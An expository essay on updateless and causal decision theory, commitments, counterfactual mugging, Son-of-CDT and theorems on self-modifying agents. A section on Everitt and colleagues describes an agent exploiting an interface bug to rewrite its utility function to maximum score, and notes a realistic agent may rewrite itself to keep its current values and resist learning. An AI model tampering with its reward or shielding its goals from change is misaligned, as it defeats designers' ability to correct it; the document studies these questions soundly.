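In the problem as Nesov posed it, the agent first hears of the game after the coin has landed. An agent that relies on actual commitments gets nothing from the game unless it has already made one that covers the case. According to LessWrong, a UDT agent behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having considered each one beforehand. A comment under Dai's first post illustrates this with a giant table, listing the best output for every input, that the AI's creator could have written with enough time and computing power. The AI should return whatever the table would list for the input it has received.

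The same reasoning applies to threats. In LessWrong's example, Alice says she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Once he has stolen something small, revenge would only add to her losses, so under standard game theory she should let it go. UDT instead compares her average losses under each policy. Suppose Alice loses 100 from a theft and another 300 if she takes revenge. If Bob would steal half the time when she is forgiving, she loses 50 on average. If the threat of revenge would reduce that to 5 per cent of the time, her average loss falls to 0.05 × 400 = 20. Revenge is the better policy only if Bob would then steal less than 12.5 per cent of the time.

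UDT does not always favour giving people what they ask for. In a problem called XOR blackmail, your house has a 1 per cent chance of a termite infestation that would cost $10,000 to treat. A reliable predictor sends you a letter saying that exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will send the predictor $100. An EDT agent pays, since paying is good evidence that the house is sound. But *UDT1.01* compares the policies as follows:

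Pay on receiving the letter: −(0.99 × $100) − (0.01 × $10,000) = −$199

Refuse: −(0.01 × $10,000) = −$100

Paying makes the letter more likely to arrive but has no effect on the termites. An agent that looks only at its situation after opening the letter misses this.

The final argument is about stability. An agent that would predictably wish it had decided differently has a reason to rewrite itself. *UDT1.01* argues that if an AI replaces its decision procedure as soon as it can, the work that went into designing the original will have been wasted. A UDT agent would judge any rewrite by the same prior it uses for everything else. Rewriting itself to refuse Omega after tails is a policy with an expected value of zero, so the agent leaves itself unchanged.

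### When a sequence of commitments reaches the same policy

Although the two pictures look very different, they can lead to the same result. Suppose each commitment rules out some policies and leaves the others available. Let Π₀ be the set of all policies, Π₁ the set left after the first commitment, and so on, so that

Π₀ ⊇ Π₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Πₙ.

Let V(π) be the expected utility of policy π under the original prior and the original utility function. If every commitment leaves at least one of the policies with the highest V, then Πₙ contains one. An agent that continues until a single policy is left will therefore finish with a policy that is optimal ex ante, after any finite number of steps.

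In Dai's own counterexample to UDT 1.0, Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must choose A or B without communicating, and each gets $10 if they choose differently. The two best policies are "A if 1, B if 2" and the reverse. Suppose the agent knows about the game before the copying and commits to choosing A if its number is 1. This rules out the second policy but leaves the first, which the agent can complete by committing to B if its number is 2. Starting with a commitment to A whatever its number is would be a mistake, because that rules out both best policies and no further commitment can bring them back.

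The agreement depends on judging every step by the original prior. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that commits before the toss compares an expected gain of $4,950 with nothing and rules out refusing. If it commits after seeing tails, it compares a loss of $100 with nothing and rules out paying. The agent may have the same utility function and reasoning skill in both cases, and end up with opposite policies only because it committed at different times.

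The timing of a commitment can matter even before the coin is visible. LessWrong describes a case in which Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent, and explains what each kind of agent would commit to at three points in time.

| When the agent commits | CDT | EDT | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scan | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| After the scan, before it sees the coin | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
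| After it sees tails | Refuse | Refuse | Pay |

After the scan, a CDT agent believes it can no longer affect Omega's prediction. Committing to pay therefore changes its expected wealth by 0.5 × (−$100) = −$50, whatever Omega has predicted. An EDT agent still treats its commitment as evidence of what Omega predicted, and changes its answer only when it sees tails. The table assumes that the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is the simulation inside Omega. If the agent does give weight to that possibility, CDT and EDT can reach the same answer as UDT.

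Ngo's frozen subagents are a mixed case. Each keeps the beliefs it had when the agent froze it, so no single prior applies to the whole series. The result will depend on what the agent happened to know when it froze each one.

### What actual agents lack

An actual agent starts making commitments only after it has already learned something about the world. Suppose Omega plays two rounds with separate coins, and the agent first considers making commitments after seeing the first coin land tails. Given its current beliefs, it will commit to paying in the second round, because it values that commitment at $4,950, but not in the first, where paying can only lose it $100. A UDT agent would pay in both. The agent could decide to adopt its original prior and pay both times, but by its current beliefs that decision would also cost it $100 for nothing.

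It also has limited computing power. *UDT1.01* considers an agent that receives one of a fixed set of observations at each step and then acts. With two possible observations, two possible acts and n steps, there are 2ⁿ − 1 histories after which the agent must act. It has two choices for each, which gives the following number of policies:

| Steps | Histories | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 128 |
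| 5 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ |

No clever search can avoid this cost in general. For any policy, one can invent an environment that rewards the agent only if it follows that policy in every conceivable circumstance, so skipping a policy might mean missing the only good one. *UDT1.01* adds that a prior over all such environments would have to contain an enormous amount of data, and the theory doesn't explain where this comes from. (Such broad priors also make learning difficult.)

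Making commitments one at a time spreads out the work of choosing a policy, but the agent would usually still have to know which policies are best to be sure that a commitment leaves one of them available. The exception is when its decisions don't affect each other. Ten unrelated choices with two options each allow 1,024 policies, but the agent can find the best one by evaluating only 20 options. A sequence of commitments is therefore safest when situations are separate, but the coordination problems that led Dai to UDT 1.1 arise when they are linked.

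An agent also has difficulty setting a policy for situations it has no concepts for. A merchant in 1800, for example, could not have had a policy about radio licences. In theory, UDT avoids this difficulty because its inputs are strings of symbols and the idealised agent considers all of them. A real agent might leave an instruction to do whatever it would have wanted if it had understood the situation. But its later self would have to work out what that was, and there may be several reasonable ways to extend the old beliefs to the new concept.

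Finally, values may change between commitments. Suppose three policies are worth 10, 10 and 0 to an agent now, and will be worth 0, 1 and 5 to its later self. If the agent rules out the third policy now and lets its later self choose between the others, it will end up with the second, which is worth 10 by its original values. Without that commitment, the later self would choose the third, which is worth 0 by the original values. UDT assumes fixed values, so it does not cover this conflict.

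### Why the later self should comply

The main objection to fixing a policy in advance is that the agent may have no reason to follow it when doing so would leave it worse off. Once Omega's coin has landed tails, for example, it is not obvious why the agent should still care which policy looked best before the toss.

An agent built with UDT pays because its program works that way. One LessWrong reader stressed that no earlier self is forcing it to do anything. But this explanation doesn't give a person, or an AI that runs on CDT, a reason to pay. Either would need some other motive or an outside mechanism.

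Ann's steering lock is a mechanism of this kind, and it works whether or not she still agrees with it. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, denies that ordinary decisions bind us in this way. When you act on yesterday's decision, you are still in rational control. The decision has not set off a mechanism that takes over your body, yet it seems to have authority over what you do. The question is where this authority comes from when you would now prefer to do something else.

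Philosophers distinguish two ways of planning when such a conflict is likely. A sophisticated chooser uses one of Strotz's two strategies, either picking the best plan she expects to carry out or spending resources to bind herself. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the outset and keeps to it because she has adopted it. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), arguing in part that it avoids spending resources on binding.

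In counterfactual mugging, suppose the agent knows about the game in advance and a penalty contract costs $50.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no arrangement and refuses | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Sophisticated, buys the contract | $9,950 | −$150 | $4,900 |
| Resolute, pays without a contract | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |

The resolute chooser does better than the sophisticated one whichever way the coin lands. But after tails, Omega has already made its prediction, and she can only lose $100 or lose nothing. She is no longer choosing between the rows of the table. The table shows that she has a good reason to want to be resolute, but to pay, she must also accept that having adopted the plan gives her a reason to act on it now.

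Gregory Kavka's 1983 toxin puzzle, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows this gap clearly. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you have the intention at midnight, you will be paid hours before you are due to drink, and you may keep the money whether or not you drink. You may not hire a hypnotist or arrange a penalty for backing out.

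Most people would drink the toxin for a million dollars, but the money is paid for intending to drink it. You can foresee that by the afternoon you will have no reason to drink, and you can't intend to do something you are confident you won't do. A sophisticated chooser therefore fails to form the intention and gets nothing, while a resolute chooser intends to drink, receives the money and then drinks.

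UDT's answer depends on what the billionaire can detect. If he detects your intention by accurately predicting whether you will drink, the policy of drinking earns the million and the policy of not drinking earns nothing, so UDT recommends drinking. If he detects only the intention you have at midnight, and you could reliably lose it by noon, the best policy would be to sincerely intend to drink and then not drink. Counterfactual mugging has no such loophole because Omega's test depends on what you would do, whatever you intend.

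One intermediate position allows some plans to bind but not others. Michael Bratman proposed a "no-regret" condition to explain why intentions are stable. Roughly, an agent should keep to a plan despite a passing temptation if she would later be glad that she did. Someone who planned to stop after one glass of wine will usually be glad the next morning that she did. Someone who drank the toxin will have been ill for a day for nothing, and someone who paid Omega after tails will be $100 poorer. The condition therefore supports resisting temptation but not paying Omega. In *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, Hinchman (2010) offers a counterexample to Bratman's account and argues that commitment depends on a complex kind of trust in oneself. Such trust can explain why a person relies on an earlier judgement that may have been sounder than her present one. It helps less after tails, because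 the later self already agrees that paying was the best policy and still asks why she should pay.

Ngo also questions whose plan the agent should follow. If the past self that UDT defers to is imaginary, an agent could defer to some other imaginary adviser instead. He describes a "Buddha Decision Theory", in which you keep all the commitments the Buddha would have made for you if he had known about your situation. The Buddha would sometimes favour his own interests over yours, but other people might also follow him, which would make it easier to cooperate with them. Ngo suggests that your past self is just the most obvious choice if you want to coordinate with other possible versions of yourself. This is a practical reason to follow its policy, but it weakens when coordination no longer benefits you.

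### Blaming the rule or the lack of ropes

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (2004) that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads an agent to disaster only because the agent cannot bind itself.

In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, fast enough that she makes all her decisions in a finite time. She can safely eat any finite number of pieces, but God will expel her from the Garden if she eats infinitely many. Suppose the first piece is worth 1/2 to her, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and expulsion is worth −1,000. Whatever she does about the other pieces, eating one more never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she gains by eating each piece. She therefore eats them all and ends up with 1 − 1,000 = −999. If she could bind herself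 to stop after ten pieces, she would get about 0.999.

Eve's case is also awkward for UDT because she has no best policy. Whatever finite number of pieces she plans to eat, eating one more would be better. An agent searching for the best policy would never finish, so it would have to settle for one that was good enough. The case also shows why a sequence of commitments must be finite to be safe. Each time Eve commits to eating one more piece, she can still choose policies worth almost 1, but after infinitely many such commitments, only the disastrous policy is left.

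Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that the defence by Arntzenius and his colleagues has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. The money pump, a standard argument against circular preferences, illustrates how much the defence might excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Alex, who prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He starts with C and $100, pays a dollar for each of three trades that he regards as improvements, and ends with C and $97. If Alex could have bound himself in advance to refuse the trades, he would have kept the $3. By the reasoning that excuses Eve's decision rule, his loss would then not count against his circular preferences. Anyone who thinks the money pump reveals a fault in those preferences therefore has a reason to doubt the defence.

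Under Meacham's own alternative, cohesive decision theory, an agent should do what it would have bound itself to do, whether or not it ever had the means to bind itself. The theory is close to UDT but lacks Dai's idea that the agent is an algorithm that may run in several places. It removes the conflict between the earlier and later selves by assuming that the earlier one is right. Anyone who believes that a rational agent should consider only what it can still affect will reject that premise.

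### Commitment theory

Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, hopes to avoid the dispute by separating decision theory, which would study which choices are rational, from commitment theory, which would study how we should force our future selves to be irrational. The central idea of commitment theory is the "great commitment", a commitment now to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He considers it tautological that everyone should make it, and thinks that people can, since someone who tells herself in the evening to get up early often does so even though she does not feel like it in the morning.

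Schmied illustrates how much this might demand with a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. You face two transparent boxes and must take one. The right-hand box will cover your living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death. Omega put the bomb there only because it predicted that you would take the right-hand box on seeing it, and its predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. Judged in advance, always taking the left-hand box is the better policy unless burning to death is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as cleaning up the glitter. Schmied concludes that someone who has made the great commitment must take the bomb.

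He presents this as a more palatable way to reach the recommendations of functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, without claiming that it is rational to take the bomb. He prefers a different framing, because he thinks any full justification would eventually run into metaphysical questions. The claim that the great commitment is tautologically good is also open to doubt, because what it would have been good to commit to depends on whose beliefs one uses, and from what date. A commenter on the post points out that people who make the commitment today have reason to be updateless only about what they learn afterwards, like the late starter who pays Omega in the second round but not in the first.

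The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, also commenting on the post, similarly separates the question of which act is rational from the question of which decision algorithm is rational. In his view, Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm may not produce the rational act. He links the second question to the statistician Leonard Savage's idea of a single "grand" decision about what to do in every possible contingency. The second question is the urgent one for an agent designing its successor, since that agent is actually choosing an algorithm. The answer still depends on the situations the successor will face. In Schwarz's variant, Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor gives the million to people disposed to take both boxes.

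A critic on LessWrong thought Schmied had conceded too much. Before accepting that we should make our future selves irrational, the critic wanted to rule out a more elegant account of rationality on which we do what is rational at all times. Elsewhere, a writer who no longer fully endorses UDT said that if his future self followed something like it, he would do so because he had concluded it was right and wanted to, not because of any commitment.

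The other person in that discussion cared only about the real world and saw no independent reason to accept rules that tie one's choices together over time. His example was a driver who rescues you from the desert only if he predicts that you will pay him in town. Once you are at the cash machine, you are better off keeping the money. The first writer thought it odd for a decision theory to let your earlier self overrule your later self if only one world is real, since your later self knows more about which one it is. The other replied that this knowledge also gives your later self different incentives.

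The driver doesn't care whether you pay from conviction or because you are bound, as long as he can predict that you will pay. But a conviction lasts only while you find the argument for it persuasive, and at the cash machine you will have $1,000 to gain by finding a flaw in that argument. If the driver thinks you might find one, he has a reason to leave you in the desert. An agent that doubts that its later self will keep its convictions would therefore do better to add a contract or a lock while it still can.

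## What an updateful agent would commit its successor to

A contract or a lock helps only if it can still affect someone. A binding promise to pay the driver in the desert may get you into his car if he has yet to decide, but it can only cost you money if he drove away an hour ago. On one view, an agent should therefore bind its later self where doing so will cause something good, and nowhere else. An updateful agent that follows CDT would choose its successor policy this way, and its choice would depend on when it gets to make it.

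### Newcomb's problem with a dated rewrite

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only a closed box ("one-box") or take both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000 ("two-box"). The closed box holds $1,000,000 only if the predictor expected the agent to one-box. Suppose the agent follows CDT, can rewrite its own code at time 2 and must choose at time 4. The predictor scans the agent at either time 1 or time 3 and fills the closed box based on that scan.

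If she scans at time 3, she examines whatever code the agent left in place at time 2, so the rewrite affects her prediction. If she is right with probability r, the two possible successors can expect:

One-boxing: r × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − r) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

One-boxing is worth more whenever r is above 50.05 per cent, so the agent rewrites itself to one-box.

If she scanned at time 1, nothing the agent does at time 2 can change her prediction. Let p be the probability that the closed box is full. The successors can now expect:

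One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p, so the agent leaves that policy in place. A good predictor will have foreseen this at time 1 and left the closed box empty. The agent may realise this while deciding, but it reckons that a rewrite would come too late to fill the box.

The agent may not know when the scan takes place. If it assigns probability q to the scan still being to come, and the predictor is perfect, one-boxing gains it an average of $1,000,000 × q − $1,000 over two-boxing. It should therefore install one-boxing if q is greater than 0.001. If its successor will be able to find out the date, the agent does better still by installing a policy of one-boxing if the scan came after the policy was installed and two-boxing if it came before.

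### Son-of-CDT

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, a draft article arguing for logical decision theory, gives the fullest statement of this result. Logical decision theory is a family of theories, closely related to UDT, that tell an agent to choose as if it controlled the output of its decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. Its supporters use the name Son-of-CDT for whatever a CDT agent would rewrite itself into. If the agent can first rewrite itself at 7am, they think its successor will use logical decision theory for correlations that arise after 7am and CDT for earlier ones.

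With a perfect predictor, the successor differs from both CDT and UDT:

| Agent at the boxes | Scan before the rewrite | Scan after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| CDT, never rewritten | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | Two-boxes, gets $1,000 | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 |
| UDT | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 | One-boxes, gets $1,000,000 |

The time of the rewrite permanently affects how the successor behaves. Suppose two CDT agents with the same goals rewrite themselves, one at 7am and the other at 9am, and a predictor scans both at 8am. When they face Newcomb's problem at noon, the successor created at 7am one-boxes and the one created at 9am two-boxes, even if they have learned exactly the same things since.

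Arbital gives a parallel case in which an agent that rewrites its code at 7am plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy. Each player gets $2 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If someone copies the agent after 7am, both copies contain the new code, so the agent wants that code to cooperate with its copy. If someone copied the agent at 6am, each copy rewrites itself separately at 7am. Neither rewrite affects the other, and defecting pays $1 more whatever the other copy does, so both install defection and get $1 each.

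In the terms used earlier, Son-of-CDT is updateless about everything it learns after its creation and updateful about everything its maker already knew.

The successor an updateful agent chooses depends on which version of the agent the predictor has examined, not on when she examines it. *Retro Blackmail*, a problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), shows how much the agent can lose as a result. A rogue researcher can work out from an agent's original source code how it will respond to blackmail, and will release a virus only if he expects it to pay. Suppose the virus would do 150 of damage and he demands 100 to stop it. If the probability of release is v, the agent expects to lose 100v with a successor that pays and 150v with one that refuses. Its choice of successor cannot change what the researcher learns from its original code, so v is the same either way and the agent keeps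 the policy of paying. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. He would not have released it against an agent that he predicted would commit itself to refusing, so that agent would have lost nothing.

The agent would not fix this weakness even if it could rewrite itself before the researcher obtained the code, because that code would still describe the agent as first written. According to *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, any procedure that a CDT agent would adopt also pays, and EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons.

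A CDT agent would not simply build a UDT successor. UDT agents leave Newcomb's problem richer because the predictor foresaw their choice. If she has already scanned the CDT agent, replacing it with a UDT agent won't put a million dollars in the box, and will cost $1,000. The agent's choice of successor also depends on the problems it expects. Arbital describes a being called Upsilon that fills the box only for agents that one-box because they always take the first option in alphabetical order. A CDT agent that expected to meet Upsilon after the rewrite would have reason to build an alphabetical chooser.

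### A principled limit or an arbitrary date

Defenders of CDT can accept all of this. Schwarz says it is uncontroversial that you should commit to one-boxing if you can do so before the prediction. In his view, your later self then makes no decision and carries out your plan like an automaton. CDT is a theory of decisions, so the behaviour of a machine that a CDT agent had good reason to build is no evidence against CDT.

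Arbital also quotes a defence of two-boxing by the philosopher James Joyce, in which Rachel two-boxes and gets $1,000 while Irene one-boxes and gets a million. Rachel admits that she would be better off if she were Irene's type. But this is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice", because Rachel never had a million dollars within reach. The same could be said for an agent that was scanned before its rewrite, since it would prefer a different past but can't change the past by giving up $1,000 now.

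A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Is causal decision theory plus self modification enough* thought that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself could deal with most such situations. Another agreed, as long as the agent has the foresight to rewrite itself before Omega scans it, but asked which decision theory it should then adopt. CDT gives the agent a way to compare candidate theories, but does not describe a good one.

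Arbital objects that CDT needs two theories, one of rational decisions and one of the odd algorithm that a rational agent would force on its future self, whereas logical decision theory has one principle for both. Before Omega's visit, a CDT agent might pay $100 for an assistant to threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the open box behind. If it later got an unexpected chance to send the assistant away, it would pay another $100 to do so. Arbital compares a rule that changes at 7am to a theory of evidence that works normally except that you must believe everything Fred from accounting tells you.

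An agent with a more uniform rule avoids this conflict. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), which sets out one logical decision theory, describes such an agent, Fiona. She faces a blackmailer who has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that an agent will pay. She refuses to pay even after she receives his letter and knows he has made this mistake. She also doesn't want to switch to CDT for the occasion, because she thinks an algorithm that did so would attract more blackmail. *Functional Decision Theory* claims that, as far as is known, agents of this kind don't want to change their decision theory in "fair" problems.

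Much depends on which problems count as fair. Arbital calls a problem fair if the payoffs depend only on what the agent is disposed to do, however it reaches its decisions. For a causal decision theorist, a problem is fair if the payoffs depend only on the physical act, and a CDT agent does as well as any other agent on such problems. Arbital also concedes that stability proves little by itself, since an agent that always chose the first option alphabetically would keep "Alphabetical Decision Theory".

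Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of logical decision theory, thinks this limit would hurt a CDT agent in bargaining. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. If a logical decision theorist predictably refuses anything below $9.99, a CDT agent proposing the split would keep only one cent. Building Son-of-CDT does not help if the opponent has already predicted what the CDT agent will build, because the CDT agent would expect a successor that held out for more to get nothing, and so would not build one.

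The two sides agree about what a CDT agent would do but disagree about whether it is a mistake. The cutoff time is arbitrary, as critics charge, because 7am is just when the agent gained the ability to rewrite itself. But the agent chooses both halves of its policy the same way, by comparing what each possible rewrite would cause. Anyone who rejects the result must also reject the idea that a rational agent ignores whatever it can no longer affect. How much the agent loses because of this limit depends on how much others knew about it before its first rewrite. An agent that nobody had studied would lose little, while one whose original code was public would remain vulnerable for as long as anyone kept a copy.

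### Actions that also choose the next policy

Other researchers have asked when a self-modifying agent would want to leave its policy alone. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study an agent whose action at each step t has two parts:

aₜ = (wₜ, πₜ₊₁)

Here wₜ is what the agent does in the world, such as a move in chess, and πₜ₊₁ is the policy that will choose its next action. The environment responds with a percept, eₜ, which is what the agent observes. The agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts it by a factor γ < 1 for every step of delay, so its expected total discounted utility is at most 1/(1 − γ).

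This agent can switch to any policy that has a name, at any time, which is more freedom than a real agent would have. Ordinary learning does not count as a switch, because a policy takes the agent's whole history as its input. A chess program may respond differently to the same position after a thousand games and still be following the same policy.

An agent can also rewrite its utility function, which changes its policy indirectly. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug in the text interface where it submits moves. Typing a certain command instead of a move replaces the agent's utility function with one that gives every outcome the maximum score of 1.

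Whether it does so depends on how it calculates the value of an action. A *hedonistic* agent scores the future by the utility function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent uses its present utility function but assumes its present policy will keep making the choices, even after a rewrite. A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly expects the new policy to make the choices.

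As a made-up example, let γ be 0.9, so the maximum value is 10. Suppose that, by the original utility function, normal play is worth 0.5 per step and the play of an agent satisfied with everything is worth 0.1 per step. The rewrite takes effect after the current step.

| Agent | Value if it does not rewrite | Value if it rewrites | Attitude to the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 1 × 10 = 10 | Wants it |
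| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10) = 1.4 | Avoids it |

The hedonistic agent may end up caring only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores. The ignorant agent doesn't have this goal, but it could damage itself by accident because it sees no difference between harmful and harmless rewrites. The realistic agent currently cares about chess and realises that its successor would lose at it.

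### Why a realistic agent can do without rewriting

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent can safely have the power to rewrite itself. Let Q₁(h, a) be the value of taking action a after history h, by the agent's original utility function and with correct expectations about who will act later. If the agent's first policy, π₁, maximises this value, then after every history h that the agent actually reaches,

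Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

At every step t, whatever policy is in force, the agent chooses as well as it would have under its original policy. It may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster, but this makes it no worse off by its original standard.

The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would act worse than π₁ after some percept. Keeping π₁ would do better after that percept and at least as well after all the others. Every percept has some chance of occurring in the model, so the successor has a strictly lower expected value and an optimal agent will not select it. The same argument applies to the next successor. Everitt and colleagues also show that there is always an optimal policy that selects itself at every step, so a realistic agent never needs to rewrite itself.

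The agent must choose perfectly and know exactly what each rewrite would do. Its beliefs and utilities must also be *modification-independent*. This means that utility depends on what the agent does and observes, whatever policies it selected along the way, and that selecting a different policy never changes the probability of the next percept. In symbols, for every history h, world action w and policy π,

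P(e | h, w, π) = P(e | h, w).

An agent that avoids harmful rewrites may also refuse to learn. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns about values, a realistic agent will want to rewrite itself to keep its current one. It may also stop exploring if exploration lowers its expected utility. The theorem guarantees only that later policies serve the original goals, so it doesn't protect an agent whose values ought to develop, like the fifteen-year-old in Ngo's discussion of values.

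Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar proposition. His agent's policy also returns an action and a next policy, and he shows that the optimal policy always returns itself. He assumes that the agent discounts at a constant rate and changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop the second condition, so their result covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. Hibbard also states explicitly that the environment has no "read or write access" to the agent's program, so it can affect the agent only through the agent's observations and respond only to the agent's actions.

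### How Newcomb's problem breaks the assumption

A predictor who scans the agent at time 3 has read access to its program. The agent's choice of policy at time 2 determines what she finds, and so whether its later self finds a million dollars in the closed box. With a perfect predictor,

P(closed box full | one-boxing policy) = 1

P(closed box full | two-boxing policy) = 0.

Modification-independence requires these probabilities to be equal. They are not, so neither theorem applies, and a CDT agent that started as a two-boxer gains $999,000 by rewriting itself.

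If she scanned at time 1, she read the program before the rewrite. A CDT agent then assigns probability p to the box being full whichever policy it selects, so modification-independence holds and the agent has no reason to rewrite itself. The theorem and the dated rewrite are therefore consistent about when a CDT agent will keep its policy, and Son-of-CDT's special date is when others can first respond to its new code.

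Blackmail raises a related difficulty. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues covers only the histories that an agent reaches, and they note that a later policy may act badly in situations that should never arise under the current one. This is harmless in their model. But if a blackmailer can read the policy, how the agent would respond to a threat may determine whether it ever receives one.

Like Good's theorem, these results show that binding gains nothing under certain conditions, which exclude the main cases where it would help. They exclude cases where binding works because someone responds to the agent's future policy, as with Ann's visible steering lock or a contract that Omega can foresee. They also require constant discounting, which excludes Strotz's consumer, whose tastes change as a date approaches. Finally, they assume that the agent never makes a mistake.

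### How small errors grow

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the model of Everitt and his colleagues but give the agent one of four imperfections. It may choose actions slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or discount the future too heavily. Each of the first three errors has size ε. They calculate how much value the agent might lose from step t onwards under each imperfection.

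| Imperfection | What ε measures | Bound on the loss at step t |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | Expected value lost, as judged when the agent chooses | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, but at most 1/(1 − γ) |
| Wrong utility function | Error in the utility of each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) |
| Wrong beliefs | Error in the probabilities of the next percept | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
| Excessive discounting | Not applicable | Depends on the agent's discount factor and the correct one |

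Only the bound for imperfect choice contains t. Suppose γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, so the most an agent can get is 100. The bound on the loss from choosing imperfectly is 0.01 at the first step, but it rises to about 1.5 after 500 further steps and reaches 100 after 917. If γ is 0.9 instead, the maximum is 10, and the agent may be losing all of it after 66 further steps.

The reason is that the agent judges its first rewrite from the first step. A loss of δ that begins at step t is worth only γᵗ⁻¹ × δ from there, so an agent that tolerates a loss of ε now will tolerate a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ later. Tětek and colleagues prove that this can really happen by constructing a chain of policies. The agent has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. Each policy in the chain hands over to the next. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, the first 66 can choose the good action, and all the later ones choose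 the worthless action for ever. Judged from the start, the chain loses

0.9⁶⁶ × 10 ≈ 0.0096,

which is within the permitted error. At step 67 the agent begins to lose everything it could have had.

An agent that can't rewrite itself avoids this if it chooses within ε of the best at every step, because it would have to reject the worthless action at step 67. This comparison assumes that its decision procedure stays equally good throughout. A fixed program could also contain an instruction to stop working after 66 steps, but it would then fail to choose within ε of the best at step 67. By that step, a self-modifying agent may no longer have the procedure that would have rejected the worthless action.

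Agents with wrong beliefs or goals don't deteriorate this way if they choose perfectly. They reject any rewrite that looks worse to them, so they preserve their original error without adding to it. That error can still be very large. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the bound is 2 for a wrong utility function but about 99.5 for wrong beliefs, and Tětek and colleagues show that the worst case is at least half of that. The two bounds are not directly comparable because ε measures something different in each case.

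These are all worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that an actual agent may do better. They also assume that nobody corrects the agent along the way. They still assume modification-independence, so their agents never meet a predictor who reads their code.

An agent that foresaw such a decline might want to forbid itself from rewriting itself. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether awareness of its own errors would make an agent more reluctant to self-modify, and point out that its reasoning about those errors would be subject to the same errors. The agent would also have little motive to impose the ban. In the chain of 66 good policies, preventing the collapse is worth less than 0.01 to the agent at the start, so it would not give up even 0.01 for a ban that would save its later self from losing 10. This is not a mistake if the discount factor reflects what the agent cares about,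 but if its designers chose the factor only to make planning easier, the agent will undervalue the commitment they would most want it to make.

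## Commitments that can be revised as the agent learns

A ban on further rewriting would prevent this decline, but it would also preserve every mistake the agent had already made. A frozen subagent has the same drawback on a smaller scale, because it keeps voting according to beliefs that the rest of the agent may have discarded. Several writers have looked for a middle course, in which the part of the agent that makes commitments keeps learning, but slowly or only under certain rules.

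### A policy chosen at an early stage

A *logical inductor* is an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before it can prove or refute them, and improves these probabilities as it computes. It works like a betting market. Simple programs trade bets on each statement, a theorem prover gradually settles the bets, and the prices serve as probabilities. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with limited computing time can make unlimited profits while risking only a fixed amount.

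Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, uses one logical inductor at two stages:

1. The agent runs the inductor for a short time, f(n), which is much less than the total time n that it has available.
2. Using these rough probabilities, it estimates the expected utility of each policy on a list and picks the best. Each policy is a program that takes the inductor's later probabilities as input and returns an action.
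3. It runs the inductor for the full time n, feeds the resulting probabilities into the chosen policy, and does what the policy prescribes.

The agent knows more in the later stage, but it has already decided in the early stage how to use that knowledge. The early stage gets f(n) steps, and Demski suggests the logarithm as one possible f. If n is a million steps, the logarithm to base 2 gives the early stage about 20 steps.

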